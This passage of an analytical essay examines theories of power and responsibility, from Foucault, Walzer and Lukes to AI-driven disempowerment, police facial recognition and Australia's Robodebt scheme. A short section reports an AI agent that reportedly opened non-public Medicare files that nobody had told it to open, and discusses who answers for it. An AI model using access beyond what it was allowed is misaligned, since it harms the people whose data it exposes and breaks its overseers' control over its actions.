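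Workers' share of income can also fall while their incomes rise. Suppose an economy's income is 100 and workers receive 60. If income doubles and workers receive 80, their share falls to 40% although they earn a third more. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people are better off but direct a smaller part of the economy. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Detecting absolute disempowerment would require comparing people's incomes with the prices of food, housing and fuel.

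The labour share could also stay at 60% while a few executives and engineers took most of the pay. And it leaves out dividends and state benefits, which could support people who no longer work. We can therefore use it to test whether work remains the main way money reaches people, but it doesn't by itself show how much influence they have.

### Resistance to AI

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such forecasts leave out the people who would fight back. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. He credits both with bringing society into the discussion of AI risk, but objects that they include only feedback that reinforces the trend, as when companies spend their profits on political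 influence and use that influence to make more profit. Neither includes feedback that counteracts the trend, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating down in a room that gets too warm.

Jedlička thinks history is full of such corrections. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters in the 1830s broke threshing machines. In 2023 American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. He also doubts that there will be one worldwide path, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over how AI is used. He blames the omission on systems thinking, which he says deals badly with agency and conflict. Honneth had made much the same criticism of Foucault.

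The criticism is somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and organise to stop it, but they argue that the companies' growing wealth and the state's growing influence over culture would make this harder. Jedlička himself notes that they expect AI-equipped security forces to hold off a revolution. The disagreement is about whether resistance would work, and the precedents don't settle it. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting direct effect, and screenwriters have leverage only while studios need them.

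Future events could help decide between the two views. If workers keep winning limits on AI in jobs it does well, Jedlička is right that resistance can change what happens. If they win only in jobs AI still does badly, that favours Kulveit and colleagues.

Jedlička's own alternative is harder to test. He proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development. The unrest might stop AI, or it might fail and leave those in charge stronger than before. He also allows that events could follow the gradual forecast for a long time before a revolt interrupted them. Since his account permits nearly any sequence of events, very little could count against it. He says he isn't offering a complete predictive model, and he leaves later research to specify when each mechanism becomes decisive. Until someone does,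 his account has the same weakness as Foucault's remarks on resistance, where Foucault predicts that resistance will occur but not what it will achieve.

### Counting the use of AI

The easiest data to collect for a forecast are about how much people use AI, but they don't separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. Two programmers might both let AI write nine-tenths of their code. One decides what the program should do, tests the results and rejects bad work, and she now finishes projects she couldn't have attempted alone. The other approves whatever the AI writes and couldn't find a fault in it. The first has gained power-to and the second may be losing it, but a survey of AI use would record the same figure for both.

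It would be more useful to measure what people can still do. Researchers could record how often reviewers overrule an AI system, plant errors to see who catches them, or ask an office to work without the system for a week. But a reviewer may never overrule the system because she is inattentive or because the system is very good, and planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake that researchers thought of. A reviewer may even spot a real error and say nothing because reporting it would expose her employer to a lawsuit. Researchers would therefore need to interview people as well as count their decisions.

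Sharma and colleagues went beyond counting use by rating conversations with Claude for their likely effect on the user's beliefs, values and actions. But their ratings concern one person at a time, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about what people can do together. A citizen might use AI to write a much better letter to her representative, whose office uses AI to send a courteous reply. Both would have good reason to be satisfied with the technology, but finding out whether anyone in the office had read the letter would take a separate inquiry.

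## Telling one political regime from another

Elections, parties and assemblies are almost absent from Foucault's account of power, though the prospect of losing an election gives representatives a reason to listen to constituents. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer thought this omission disastrous. In *The Politics of Michel Foucault* (1983), he argued that a theorist who finds discipline in prisons, schools and factories alike, but has no place for law and the state, can't tell a liberal society from a totalitarian one.

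Walzer accepted much of Foucault's description. He thought readers would recognise their own lives in it, since they too get up to an alarm, work to a routine and undergo inspections. He also agreed that prisons intensify what happens in more ordinary places. But living by a timetable is very different from being in prison, and he thought Foucault consistently underestimated the difference.

### The state as the framework of discipline

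The people who run disciplinary institutions try to extend their reach and discretion. Walzer argued that in the end only the state can stop them. A liberal state holds prisons, schools and asylums to their limits. A totalitarian state overrides those limits, so that education becomes indoctrination, asylums become prisons and prisons become concentration camps. A list of the disciplinary techniques used under each state would be much the same, since both use timetables, files and examinations.

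The state also affects what resistance can achieve. In Walzer's words, it "holds open or radically shuts down the possibility of local resistance". His example is the American factory revolts of the 1930s, which led to collective bargaining and grievance procedures. These restrained scientific management, the detailed control of how workers do their jobs. Scientific management is one of the disciplines Foucault describes. The workers needed solidarity, but Walzer thought they also needed some support from a liberal and democratic state.

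The history of strikes supports his view, though it shows that liberal states have used violence too. In 1937 Chicago police shot dead ten people at a steelworkers' demonstration. In 1962 Soviet troops killed more than twenty people during a strike in Novocherkassk. It would be hard to tell the two countries apart from the shootings alone, but what followed was different. The American union went on organising, and five years later, under federal pressure, the steel company recognised it. The Soviet authorities executed seven people and kept the killings secret for decades.

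Walzer made a similar point about prison revolts. Prisoners complain of brutality, favouritism and punishments that go beyond their sentences, so they want the rule of law. Foucault said in a 1971 interview that the ultimate goal of his own prison campaign was to question the distinction between the innocent and the guilty, not to win longer visits or flush toilets. Innocent prisoners, however, have good reason to want that distinction kept.

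Walzer's argument is weaker on where the limits come from. He held that bodies of knowledge restrain power as well as serve it, because psychiatry, for example, distinguishes confining the mad from confining political dissidents. But Soviet psychiatrists confined dissidents with a diagnosis, "sluggish schizophrenia", that their profession officially recognised. Psychiatry cannot restrain a state that can decide what counts as good psychiatry. This supports Walzer's point about the importance of the state, but it means that the limits depend on independent courts and professions.

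### The two archipelagos

Foucault called the network of disciplinary institutions a "carceral archipelago", which recalls Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's name for the Soviet camps, the Gulag archipelago. Some young leftists took up the parallel and said that everyone had a Gulag of their own, in the hospital or in the head. Foucault firmly rejected this. Walzer credited him for this, but found in his work no principled distinction between the two archipelagos and no explanation of why Western societies had stopped short of the Gulag. One of Foucault's followers had concluded that the Russian Revolution failed because it left the old hierarchies and disciplinary techniques in place. Walzer thought this exactly wrong, since the Bolsheviks overwhelmed the old hierarchies and enormously expanded the use of discipline.

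Walzer believed that Foucault could not explain why France had no Gulag without evaluating the liberal state positively. That seems too strong. A historian can point to France's courts, newspapers and opposition parties as the explanation without approving of France. *Discipline and Punish* lacks such an explanation, but nothing in Foucault's method prevents him from giving one. He would need an evaluation only if he wanted to add that the French were better off for it.

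The contrast between liberal and totalitarian states is also rather coarse. In the 1950s Britain held tens of thousands of Kenyans in detention camps, most without trial, while people in Britain kept the ordinary protection of the courts. Walzer's question about limits is a good one, but it has to be asked about particular people as well as whole states.

### Whether any change can be a gain

*Discipline and Punish* opens with the execution of Robert-François Damiens, who was tortured to death in Paris in 1757 for stabbing Louis XV. Foucault then quotes a timetable written about eighty years later for young prisoners. Most readers today would call the change an improvement, but Taylor argued that Foucault was not entitled to call it one.

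Taylor argues that a change of regime is a gain in freedom only if some standard applies both to the regime people leave and to the one they enter. If every regime has its own truth, as he takes Foucault to hold, it presumably has its own idea of freedom too. Each regime then does well by its own standard, and no standard covers both. Nobody who moves between them can say that they have become freer, even if they got out of the Gulag and settled in Paris.

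The conclusion follows only if the standards of different regimes never overlap, and they plainly do. People in 1757 knew that Damiens was in agony, which was the purpose of the execution. According to Rothfork's *Questions & Answers #6*, a set of teaching notes on Taylor's essay, modern humanitarianism has since replaced the idea of an order that stands above ordinary life. The disagreement is therefore about how much the pain matters, and people can argue about that. On Visker's reading of the regime of truth, Foucault could accept this.

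Taylor thinks people can compare regimes without a neutral standpoint because their history has given them shared humanitarian values and ideas of freedom, even though they argue about how to balance them. Regimes look equally arbitrary only to someone who imagines belonging to none of them. Rothfork uses growing up as an illustration. An adult can look back on a child's ideas about sex and see what was wrong with them, although a later stage may reveal faults in the adult's ideas too.

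The illustration also shows a danger, because a later regime isn't always better than the one it replaced. A totalitarian school teaches its pupils to look down on the previous regime too. A comparison is more convincing when it relies on something people already wanted under the old regime. For example, from 1992 East Germans could read the files that the Stasi, the secret police, had kept on them. Many had wondered for years who was informing on them, and they didn't have to adopt West German ideas to count finding out as a gain.

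### Foucault on the fear of the state

In lectures that were published in full only in 2004, Foucault had attacked the confusion that Walzer blamed him for. In the first series, *Foucault's Lectures on 'Security, Territory, Population' at the College de France (1977-78)*, he describes how people began around 1600 to treat the state as something to think about and deliberately act on, and says this was crucial to the form its institutions took. In the next year's series, *The Birth of Biopolitics*, he used "governmentality" for the ways some people direct the conduct of others, and meant the idea to apply both to the treatment of patients and to a whole country's economic policy.

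On 7 March 1979 Foucault turned to what he called "state phobia". People with this phobia believe that the state has a built-in drive to take over society, and that welfare, fascist and totalitarian states are all branches of one tree. Such a critic can start with the offices that run social security and arrive, after some slippages and plays on words, at concentration camps. Foucault called such criticism inflationary. In his example, a court gives a rather severe sentence to someone who smashed a cinema's display case, and people announce that the state is turning fascist, although courts passed such sentences, and worse ones, long before fascist states existed. The critic doesn't need to look closely at the case, having already condemned it on the basis of the worst thing the state might become.

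Foucault also thought these critics didn't know where their fear came from. He found it fully formed among the neoliberal economists of the 1930s and 1940s. In 1943 Wilhelm Röpke attacked Britain's Beveridge plan for social insurance, arguing that it would concentrate power and income in the state, and Friedrich Hayek warned that Britain risked repeating Germany's fate. This origin might embarrass a left-wing critic of the state, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken.

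Foucault himself proposed that welfare states and totalitarian states have different origins. He saw a totalitarian state as one that a party has subordinated to itself. He therefore located its principle in the party, a new kind of organisation that appeared in Europe at the end of the nineteenth century, rather than in the growth of the state. He said he might try to show this the following year if he still held these ideas, but his next lectures were about confession in early Christianity.

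Even as a sketch, this answers one of Walzer's charges. Walzer wrote that Foucault seemed to disbelieve in principle in a dictator, party or state that shapes disciplinary institutions, but the sketch describes a party that does something very like that. Two weeks earlier, Foucault had also set out the legal distinctions that Walzer found missing from his work. Under despotism, an order binds people because the sovereign wills it. In a police state, in the older sense of the term, an official's decision in a single case has the same force as a general law. Under the rule of law, the authorities may act only within laws that limit them in advance, and citizens can take them to court. Nineteenth-century jurists disagreed about which court should hear these cases. English writers held that France did not have the rule of law because its administrative courts heard complaints against the state,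 and the English regarded those courts as part of the state. But Foucault drew these distinctions to explain what the neoliberals wanted for the economy, and didn't apply them to prisons.

Foucault's theory supplies most of the grounds for his attack on state phobia. As a genealogist, he is well placed to object when someone invents a shared origin for welfare offices and concentration camps. He needs no moral standard to make this objection, because it is about bad history. But it is also a problem for *Discipline and Punish*, which encourages readers to link schools to prisons just as quickly.

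Foucault could show that the two kinds of regime differ, but he gave no reason to prefer one of them. He complained that state phobia lets critics disqualify "the better by the worst", which implies that some arrangements are better than others. He seems to have noticed this, because he immediately added that the cinema case was obviously not an example of the better. Later in the lecture he said that he wasn't making a value judgement about liberal government, and that people might legitimately hate the state.

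Foucault was less reserved outside the lecture hall. In 1977 he campaigned against France's extradition of Klaus Croissant, a lawyer for the West German terrorist group the Red Army Faction. But he broke with those who thought West Germany was becoming fascist and supported the group's violence for that reason. He appealed to a "right of the governed", which he considered more precise than human rights. Such a right would be a standard for comparing regimes, but the 1979 lectures don't develop it.

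### One technology under two legal orders

Police facial recognition is a good test because police forces under very different governments use much the same technique. Software measures the faces that pass a camera, compares them with stored images, and alerts an officer to a likely match.

In March 2018 Ed Bridges protested outside an arms fair in Cardiff while South Wales Police were scanning faces there. He sued the force with the support of Liberty, a civil-liberties group, but lost in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. It held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force had never properly checked the software for bias by race or sex.

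In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin online and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for demonstrating without notifying the authorities, and he lost his appeal. Russia had already left the European Convention on Human Rights when the European Court of Human Rights ruled on his case in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). The Court accepted that the police had used facial recognition on him and held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression.

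| | South Wales | Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Compares passing faces with police images | Much the same |
| Whom it scans | Anyone who walks past | Anyone who walks past |
| What happened to the protester | He went home and sued | Police arrested him and a court fined him |
| Whether a court in the country overruled the police | Yes, on appeal | No |
| What opponents could do | Campaign openly and pay for a lawsuit | Glukhin's one-man protest was itself the offence |

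A description of techniques covers the first two rows and reveals a good deal. In both cities people can see the cameras but can't tell what the software infers about them, much as Bentham intended for his inmates. Anyone who expects the police to scan a protest may decide to stay at home. The limits were also not already in place in British law. Both courts made much the same objection, that the rules hardly restricted whom the police could look for or where.

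Explaining the other rows requires an account of courts, appeals and political opposition. These rows support Walzer, because the two men had similar complaints and the decisive difference was whether anyone with authority over the police would act on them. But the victory in Wales was limited, since the Court of Appeal also found that scanning Bridges had been proportionate, and the force later rewrote its rules and resumed using the cameras. A follower of Foucault could argue that the lawsuit helped the technique spread by making it respectable.

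To judge whether the law restrains the police or only makes their actions look legitimate, it would help to know how often a ruling has prevented them from scanning a crowd they wanted to scan, and whether someone on the watchlist by mistake can find out and get off it. It would also help to know whether a party that promised to ban the cameras could campaign freely, win an election and carry out the ban. Counting cameras or noting that a court exists can't settle the question.

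## Finding who is responsible when power has no holder

Ed Bridges could sue South Wales Police because the force was identifiable and had a duty to obey the courts. People harmed by power without a holder seem to have nobody comparable to sue. Critics of Foucault conclude that his theory leaves nobody to blame and therefore excuses those who profit.

The argument's first premise is that people are to blame for an outcome only if they had the power to prevent it. Its second is that nobody has power over the outcome in a system that nobody directs. From these it follows that nobody is to blame for the outcome, not even the people who benefit from it.

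The middle step is mistaken. Foucault denied that anyone directs the whole, but he accepted that people within it pursue their own aims. Someone who couldn't have prevented the whole may still have been able to refuse her part in it. A person who isn't to blame may also still owe something, just as someone who innocently buys stolen goods has to give them back.

Hayward and Lukes (2008) debate the problem in *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue named after a scene in John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer threatens to shoot the driver who is about to bulldoze his home. The driver answers that the bank gave the order, that the bank takes its own orders from the East, and that if he dies another driver will do the job. Even if all this is true and shooting him wouldn't save the house, the driver could still be doing something wrong by bulldozing it.

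### Power as a ground for responsibility

Lukes argues that we look for the powerful partly to know whom to hold responsible. On his view, agents, whether individuals or organisations, have power over an outcome if they could make a difference to it by acting or failing to act, even if they don't intend the effect or notice the problem. An agent who cannot do otherwise has no power and merely passes on pressure from the structure of rules, roles and incentives within which people act.

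Lukes's main example is the shortage of decent, affordable homes for poor and black residents of older American cities. A landlord who turns away black tenants is powerful and responsible. So is an official who could ease the shortage but does nothing. To the extent that the shortage is the unplanned result of many people pursuing their own interests, he calls it structural and doesn't attribute it to power.

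Lukes wants to keep this distinction because powerful people like to blame the system. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the Constitution made state and local officials the first to respond. Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending supplies and a rescue team. Evans's choice suggests that some officials wrongly believed they couldn't act outside normal procedure. But sending supplies is a much smaller step than sending combat troops to police an American city, so Evans's choice doesn't prove that Rumsfeld was equally free to act. Lukes accepts that people will disagree about where structural limits lie.

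### Constraint without a culprit

Clarissa Hayward, an American political scientist, thinks Lukes's definition leaves out equally important constraints. Until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on close to a third of new American housing, and less than 2% of those mortgages went to African Americans. The officials who ran this programme fit Lukes's definition of the powerful. But the programme also gave white families property in segregated suburbs, and so an interest in protecting its value.

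Hayward writes that by 2008 no government agency discriminated in this way, yet the pattern continued. Suburbs decided what builders could put up and spent their taxes on their own residents. Few people would blame a family for moving to such a suburb, but many such moves drained the cities of tax revenue. Hayward argues that theorists of power should study such constraints whenever they are significant, unequal, made by people and possible to remedy.

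Hayward (2006) argues in *On power and responsibility*, a reply to Lukes, that power relations are more legitimate the more they enable the people they affect to help reshape them. A suburb that bans apartment blocks does badly by this standard, because the people it keeps out, who would have to rent, can't vote there. The criticism holds even if everyone on the zoning board means well.

Lukes replies that people can study and change these constraints without calling them power, and that Hayward's hopes for change still depend on agents. He is right that a remediable constraint is one that somebody could remedy, but that somebody may be a group that hasn't formed yet. For example, a thousand homeowners might be able to end the ban by voting together, though none could end it alone. If Lukes counts them as powerful already, his definition covers nearly everything that Hayward wants to include.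 If he counts them as powerful only once they organise, the ban stops being a matter of power when nobody is challenging it, which is when it is most secure.

Lukes also ties responsibility to power too tightly. He says people who could help to remedy an injustice they didn't cause are "responsible and thus powerful". Yet he points out that an office can make someone answerable for things she had no part in causing. A new housing commissioner without a budget, for example, may have to answer for a housing shortage because of her job but have no power to ease it.

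Hayward's account has a different weakness. If everyone shares in exercising structural power, the discriminating landlord can present himself as one contributor among millions. She admits that talk of structure can help guilty people evade blame, and says theorists should hold such people responsible as well. But neither she nor Lukes gives a method for deciding how much of a shortage is the landlord's doing.

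Dowding (2008), in *Agency and structure*, suggests that the choice between the two vocabularies depends on what someone is asking and which responsibilities they want to assign, so both descriptions can be true. This settles much of the dispute over the word "power", but Bates (2010), in *Re-structuring Power*, argues that each framework leaves some cases unexplained because neither fully shows how power works through structure and agency together. A separate problem is whether a constraint can count as domination when there is no dominating agent.

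### Cause, blame, ability and repair

Lukes lists moral, political, legal and historical responsibility. In practice, it is clearer to ask who helped cause an outcome, who is to blame for it, who can change it and who owes repair. These may be different people.

The family that moved to the suburb contributed very slightly to the city's decline. It isn't to blame if it did nothing it should have known was wrong, and it can't change the zoning law by itself, although a state legislature might be able to. The family may still owe something, though. If its house gained value because the government kept black buyers out of the market, a tax on the gain could be fair without implying that the family did anything wrong. The family's innocence isn't enough reason to reject that tax, so an opponent would also need to argue about when people may keep the benefits of an injustice.

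Reformers can use a theory of power that doesn't assign blame, because blame depends on what people knew and could have done, while reform depends on what people are able to change from now on. Hayward cites legal scholars who challenge the independence of American suburbs. These scholars need to know which rules produce the unequal pattern and what would happen under different ones, but they don't need to show that a mayor acted badly. Foucault's descriptions of timetables and case files can help reformers in the same way, provided the reformers find someone able to carry out the changes they want.

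### How Robodebt produced debts

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, shows how these questions apply in practice. Catherine Holmes led a royal commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence. The overview of her findings, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains the method.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office holds totals reported by employers, which may cover a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared these totals with the income people had declared, and told them to explain any difference online. If they didn't respond, couldn't explain it or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had reported.

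Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. She declares everything correctly. If her employer reports this as income for the whole year, averaging spreads it into $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The system then treats her as having earned money while she claimed benefits, and bills her for an overpayment that never happened.

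The department had compared the same kinds of records before, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to check. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. It also left people to disprove their debts, which could require payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The letters omitted the compliance section's telephone number to push people online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials had good reason to expect that the system would average most people's incomes.

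*Accountability and justice*, a paper that made the case for a royal commission, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued roughly 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. According to the Royal Commission into the scheme, the government persisted with it until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero all debts based on averaging.

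### Who made the decisions

Robodebt must have looked like power without a holder to the people who received the letters. Responsibility was also split within the government, where one department ran the payments, another was in charge of policy, and the tax office supplied the data. The Goulburn Post reports that the commission criticised this separation of responsibilities, along with "woefully inadequate record keeping practices". Even so, the commission obtained more than 958,000 documents, heard 115 witnesses, and could date the important steps.

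In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services raised concerns that averaging might be unlawful. In February 2015 a minute to ministers reported the department's advice that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that officials should develop the idea and work on the necessary legal change. By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said no new legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme.

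The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which reported in March 2026. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that the NACC examined only whether the six had behaved corruptly in particular events, not the whole history. It found that two public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four people had not. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* summarises the royal commission's findings about the ministers.

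| Person | Royal commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Failed to ask obvious questions about whether the scheme was legal | No corrupt conduct |
| Marise Payne, human services minister | Could not reasonably have known of the legal concerns | Not among the six |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Took no steps to correct a proposal that was apt to mislead ministers | No corrupt conduct |
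| Mark Withnell, public servant | Referred for investigation | Intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, public servant | Referred for investigation | Intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |

The columns differ partly because the two bodies applied different tests: a minister can neglect his duty without being corrupt. But the two bodies also seem to have read Morrison's role differently. The royal commission had referred him for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. The anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

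The referrals will not lead to any prosecutions. The NACC concluded that there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence by Withnell or Wilson beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts can't hear key admissions made during its investigation. One victim called this "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The article also reports that the welfare agency took $11,500 from a Melbourne woman's bank account without warning.

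Robodebt counts against inferring that nobody is to blame from the fact that nobody directed the whole system, and against Foucault's advice not to ask who has the power. An inquiry that followed this advice might have described the letters and the averaging well but missed what happened to the proposal between 20 February and 3 March. A system can appear to have no one in charge because its records are poor, so an inquiry should search for a holder before concluding that power has none.

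However, two people's deceptions don't explain why the scheme ran for four years. Holmes found that the Ombudsman, the information commissioner, the appeals tribunal and the office overseeing government legal services had all failed to hinder it. She also blamed a long habit, among politicians on both sides, of setting taxpayers against people on welfare. That habit is closer to what Foucault described, since no single politician invented the attitude and officials acted on it when they designed the scheme.

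### Repair and reform without a verdict

The government cancelled the averaged debts three years before the royal commission reported and almost six years before any finding of corruption. It could tell that it had no right to the money without knowing who was at fault. If redress had depended on finding a culprit, many victims would have waited much longer, and those harmed only by honest mistakes might have received nothing.

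Most of the reforms recommended by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) didn't depend on assigning blame. The commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that officials attach any legal advice on the point. It also proposed a body to audit automated decision systems and a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review and published algorithms that independent experts could examine. Only a few recommendations concern punishment, such as one to allow disciplinary declarations against former agency heads.

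The rule about legal advice would have made it much harder to leave the lawyers' warning out of the Cabinet proposal, but it can't make officials honest or ministers curious. Holmes wrote that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day. The NACC was more confident, at least about the kind of corrupt conduct it had found, which it thought existing reforms should be enough to prevent. We won't know whether they are enough until a minister badly wants savings that the law doesn't allow.

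### An act that nobody ordered

Officials chose the rule that Robodebt's software applied. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a program that chooses its own steps to complete a task, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Reportedly, no person had ordered it to.

Nobody ordered the agent to open the files, just as no official ordered each false debt in Australia, but that doesn't show that nobody is responsible. On Lukes's broad view of agency, people who gave the agent its task and internet access, or who could have monitored and stopped it, had power over the outcome if they could have prevented it.

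Whether officials or developers are to blame depends on what they could have foreseen. Officials who choose to average incomes know the software will do so, but a developer may not know which steps an AI agent will take. This ignorance excuses the developer only if the risk was hard to foresee and the developer took reasonable precautions. The excuse would be weak if similar agents had already gone beyond their permissions in tests. An investigator would need the agent's logs, the earlier test results and a record of who approved the agent's access.

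Responsibility for repair is easier to assign. A company could reasonably be required to tell the people whose files its agent opened, and to pay for any damage, even if its staff had been careful. The company chose to run the agent and could bear the cost better than those people could. Saying "the AI did it" identifies the immediate cause but doesn't inform or compensate the people affected.

### Mühlhoff's case for collective responsibility

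An investigator of Robodebt or the Medicare portal can at least start with an organisation. In *The Ethics of AI* (2025), Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician at Osnabrück University, considers harms to which nearly everyone contributes. He argues that firms can build systems that predict and influence people's behaviour only because vast numbers of people use digital services and leave data behind. Those predictions can harm others, for instance through discrimination.

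No single user makes this possible, and one user leaving makes no difference. Mühlhoff therefore thinks it is pointless to divide the blame among individuals. He also denies that the harm is the sum of many small contributions, comparing users to a crowd whose movement is more than its members' separate steps. Like Hayward, he draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people can share responsibility for changing an injustice that arises even though most of them follow accepted rules.

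Users have no common identity or purpose, so they can't yet act as a group. Mühlhoff uses Young's term "serial collectivity" for people who behave alike without acting together. He thinks users become a real collective by taking responsibility, which means supporting political movements and strong regulation of the technology industry. He warns against merely telling people to become better consumers, because this shifts the burden from the industry to its customers. But he also thinks leaving everything to politicians would make people passive.

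Mühlhoff's proposal answers the charge that power without a holder leaves nobody responsible, and it directs reform at the companies instead of excusing them. It is less clear that he avoids blaming users. He says that his idea of responsibility is forward-looking, yet he also calls users "unwitting accomplices" and describes their collective behaviour as ethically blameworthy. A person who has to use an online service to apply for a job is hardly an accomplice to what the service does with her data. Mühlhoff could drop these accusations and keep his proposal, because people can have a duty to help change a system without having done wrong by using it.

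The proposal also fits some systems better than others. Robodebt used income figures that employers had sent to the tax office, not information that the people it harmed had carelessly exposed. It is reasonable to say that all Australians shared responsibility for the scheme if this means that they should have voted and protested against it. But as an explanation of how the scheme came about, the statement is no better than the claim after Katrina that the system had failed and that everyone and no one was responsible.

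Mühlhoff doesn't say how much each person has to do, either. Equal duties would be too heavy for a user with two jobs and too light for a company director. Lukes's question about who could make a difference is a better guide, since it places heavier duties on people who can do more to change the outcome. A director may answer, like Steinbeck's driver, that if her firm stopped collecting the data, a rival would take its place. Even if she is right, she can support a law that binds the rival too, and she is to blame if she pays lobbyists to defeat it.

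## The defence that Foucault condemned domination, not power

In an interview on 20 January 1984, five months before he died, Foucault said that power becomes domination when someone stops other people from changing an arrangement that suits them. A company director does this when she pays lobbyists to defeat a law that would change an arrangement she benefits from. Foucault's defenders rely heavily on this distinction between power and domination. If he objected to domination and not to power in general, he had the standard that Fraser had said he lacked.

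### The interview of January 1984

Foucault distinguishes three levels of power in the interview, which appears in English in his *Ethics* (1997). The loosest are strategic games, in which people try to steer one another's conduct and positions can change quickly. He gives the conversation itself as an example, since an interviewer may start out intimidated by an older man, who may end up intimidated by the interviewer's youth.

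States of domination are at the other extreme. In them, power relations "remain blocked, frozen", because an individual or group has used economic, political or military means to prevent any reversal. Foucault's example is marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could deceive her husband, take his money or refuse him sex, but these were tricks that never reversed the situation. Between the two levels he puts techniques of government, the methods people use to run anything from an institution to a household. He thought these needed study because people often use them to establish and maintain domination.

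These distinctions let Foucault deny that power is evil. He sees nothing wrong with a teacher who knows more than her pupils and tells them what to do. The problem, he says, is how to keep a child from falling under a teacher's "arbitrary and unnecessary authority". He doesn't think a society can exist without power relations, so he rejects as utopian the hope, which he associates with Habermas, that completely transparent communication could dissolve them. He thinks people should instead look for laws, management techniques and personal ethics that let them play these games "with as little domination as possible" ("with a minimum of domination" in the translation Freyenhagen quotes).

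Foucault also says that liberation is sometimes a condition for practising freedom, and mentions liberation from male power. Taylor had thought Foucault's theory ruled this out. Foucault adds only that liberation opens up new power relations, which people then have to keep under control.

Foucault describes domination in two ways that don't quite match. In his general definition, somebody blocks the relations of power, but in his example of marriage the relations are already fixed and he names nobody who fixed them. The second description suits theories of power without a holder much better, since a critic can use it without finding a culprit. But even in the marriage example, each wife had a husband who benefited, so domination still has a dominant party.

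### Five charges in one

Freyenhagen thinks that critics who accuse Foucault of cryptonormativism have run together at least five charges:

1. Foucault's official position is neutral, yet he condemns what he describes.
2. He needs a common measure, valid beyond any one society, to tell better practices from worse ones.
3. He relies on values of his own but leaves too few clues for anyone to work out what they are.
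4. He brings evils to light, but exposing evils doesn't amount to having an alternative.
5. He owes a philosophical foundation for whatever values he holds.

In the interview, Foucault says openly that there should be as little domination as possible, so he is neither neutral nor secretive. This is a good answer to the first and third charges as they apply to his last years.

It is less certain that this defence also clears the earlier books. Foucault admits in the interview that he may not have used the right words when he first became interested in power. Freyenhagen compares such late remarks to a witness's testimony, which a court accepts even though it comes after the event. The comparison is fair, but a witness may also make the story more consistent in retrospect, and by 1984 Foucault had heard the objection that there can be no freedom if power is everywhere. Freyenhagen invites readers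 to find the same aim in everything Foucault wrote from his 1961 history of madness onwards, but concedes that he can't demonstrate this in a single paper.

This defence partly answers the second charge. If domination is worse than open relations, a critic can rank institutions by how close they come to domination. But Freyenhagen doesn't claim that this ranking holds for every society in history. He thinks Foucault always speaks from within a particular situation, and that wanting less domination may be the outlook of modern people in general. Someone with that outlook can use it to judge the France of 1757, though it might not have persuaded anyone who lived there.

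Freyenhagen rejects the last two charges instead of answering them. He thinks critics overlooked Foucault's values because they expected a positive ideal and a justification for it. Whether a critic can do without both depends on how the standard works.

### Freedom to resist and reversible roles

Foucault's texts leave unclear whether domination differs from power in kind or only in degree. In *Subject and Power* (1982), he wrote that slavery isn't a power relation when the slave is in chains, because power requires people who are free to act. This suggests a sharp line between freedom and domination. But he also called the nineteenth-century wife dominated, though she had some freedom. In a 1983 interview that Freyenhagen quotes, Foucault wondered whether the distinction was merely verbal.

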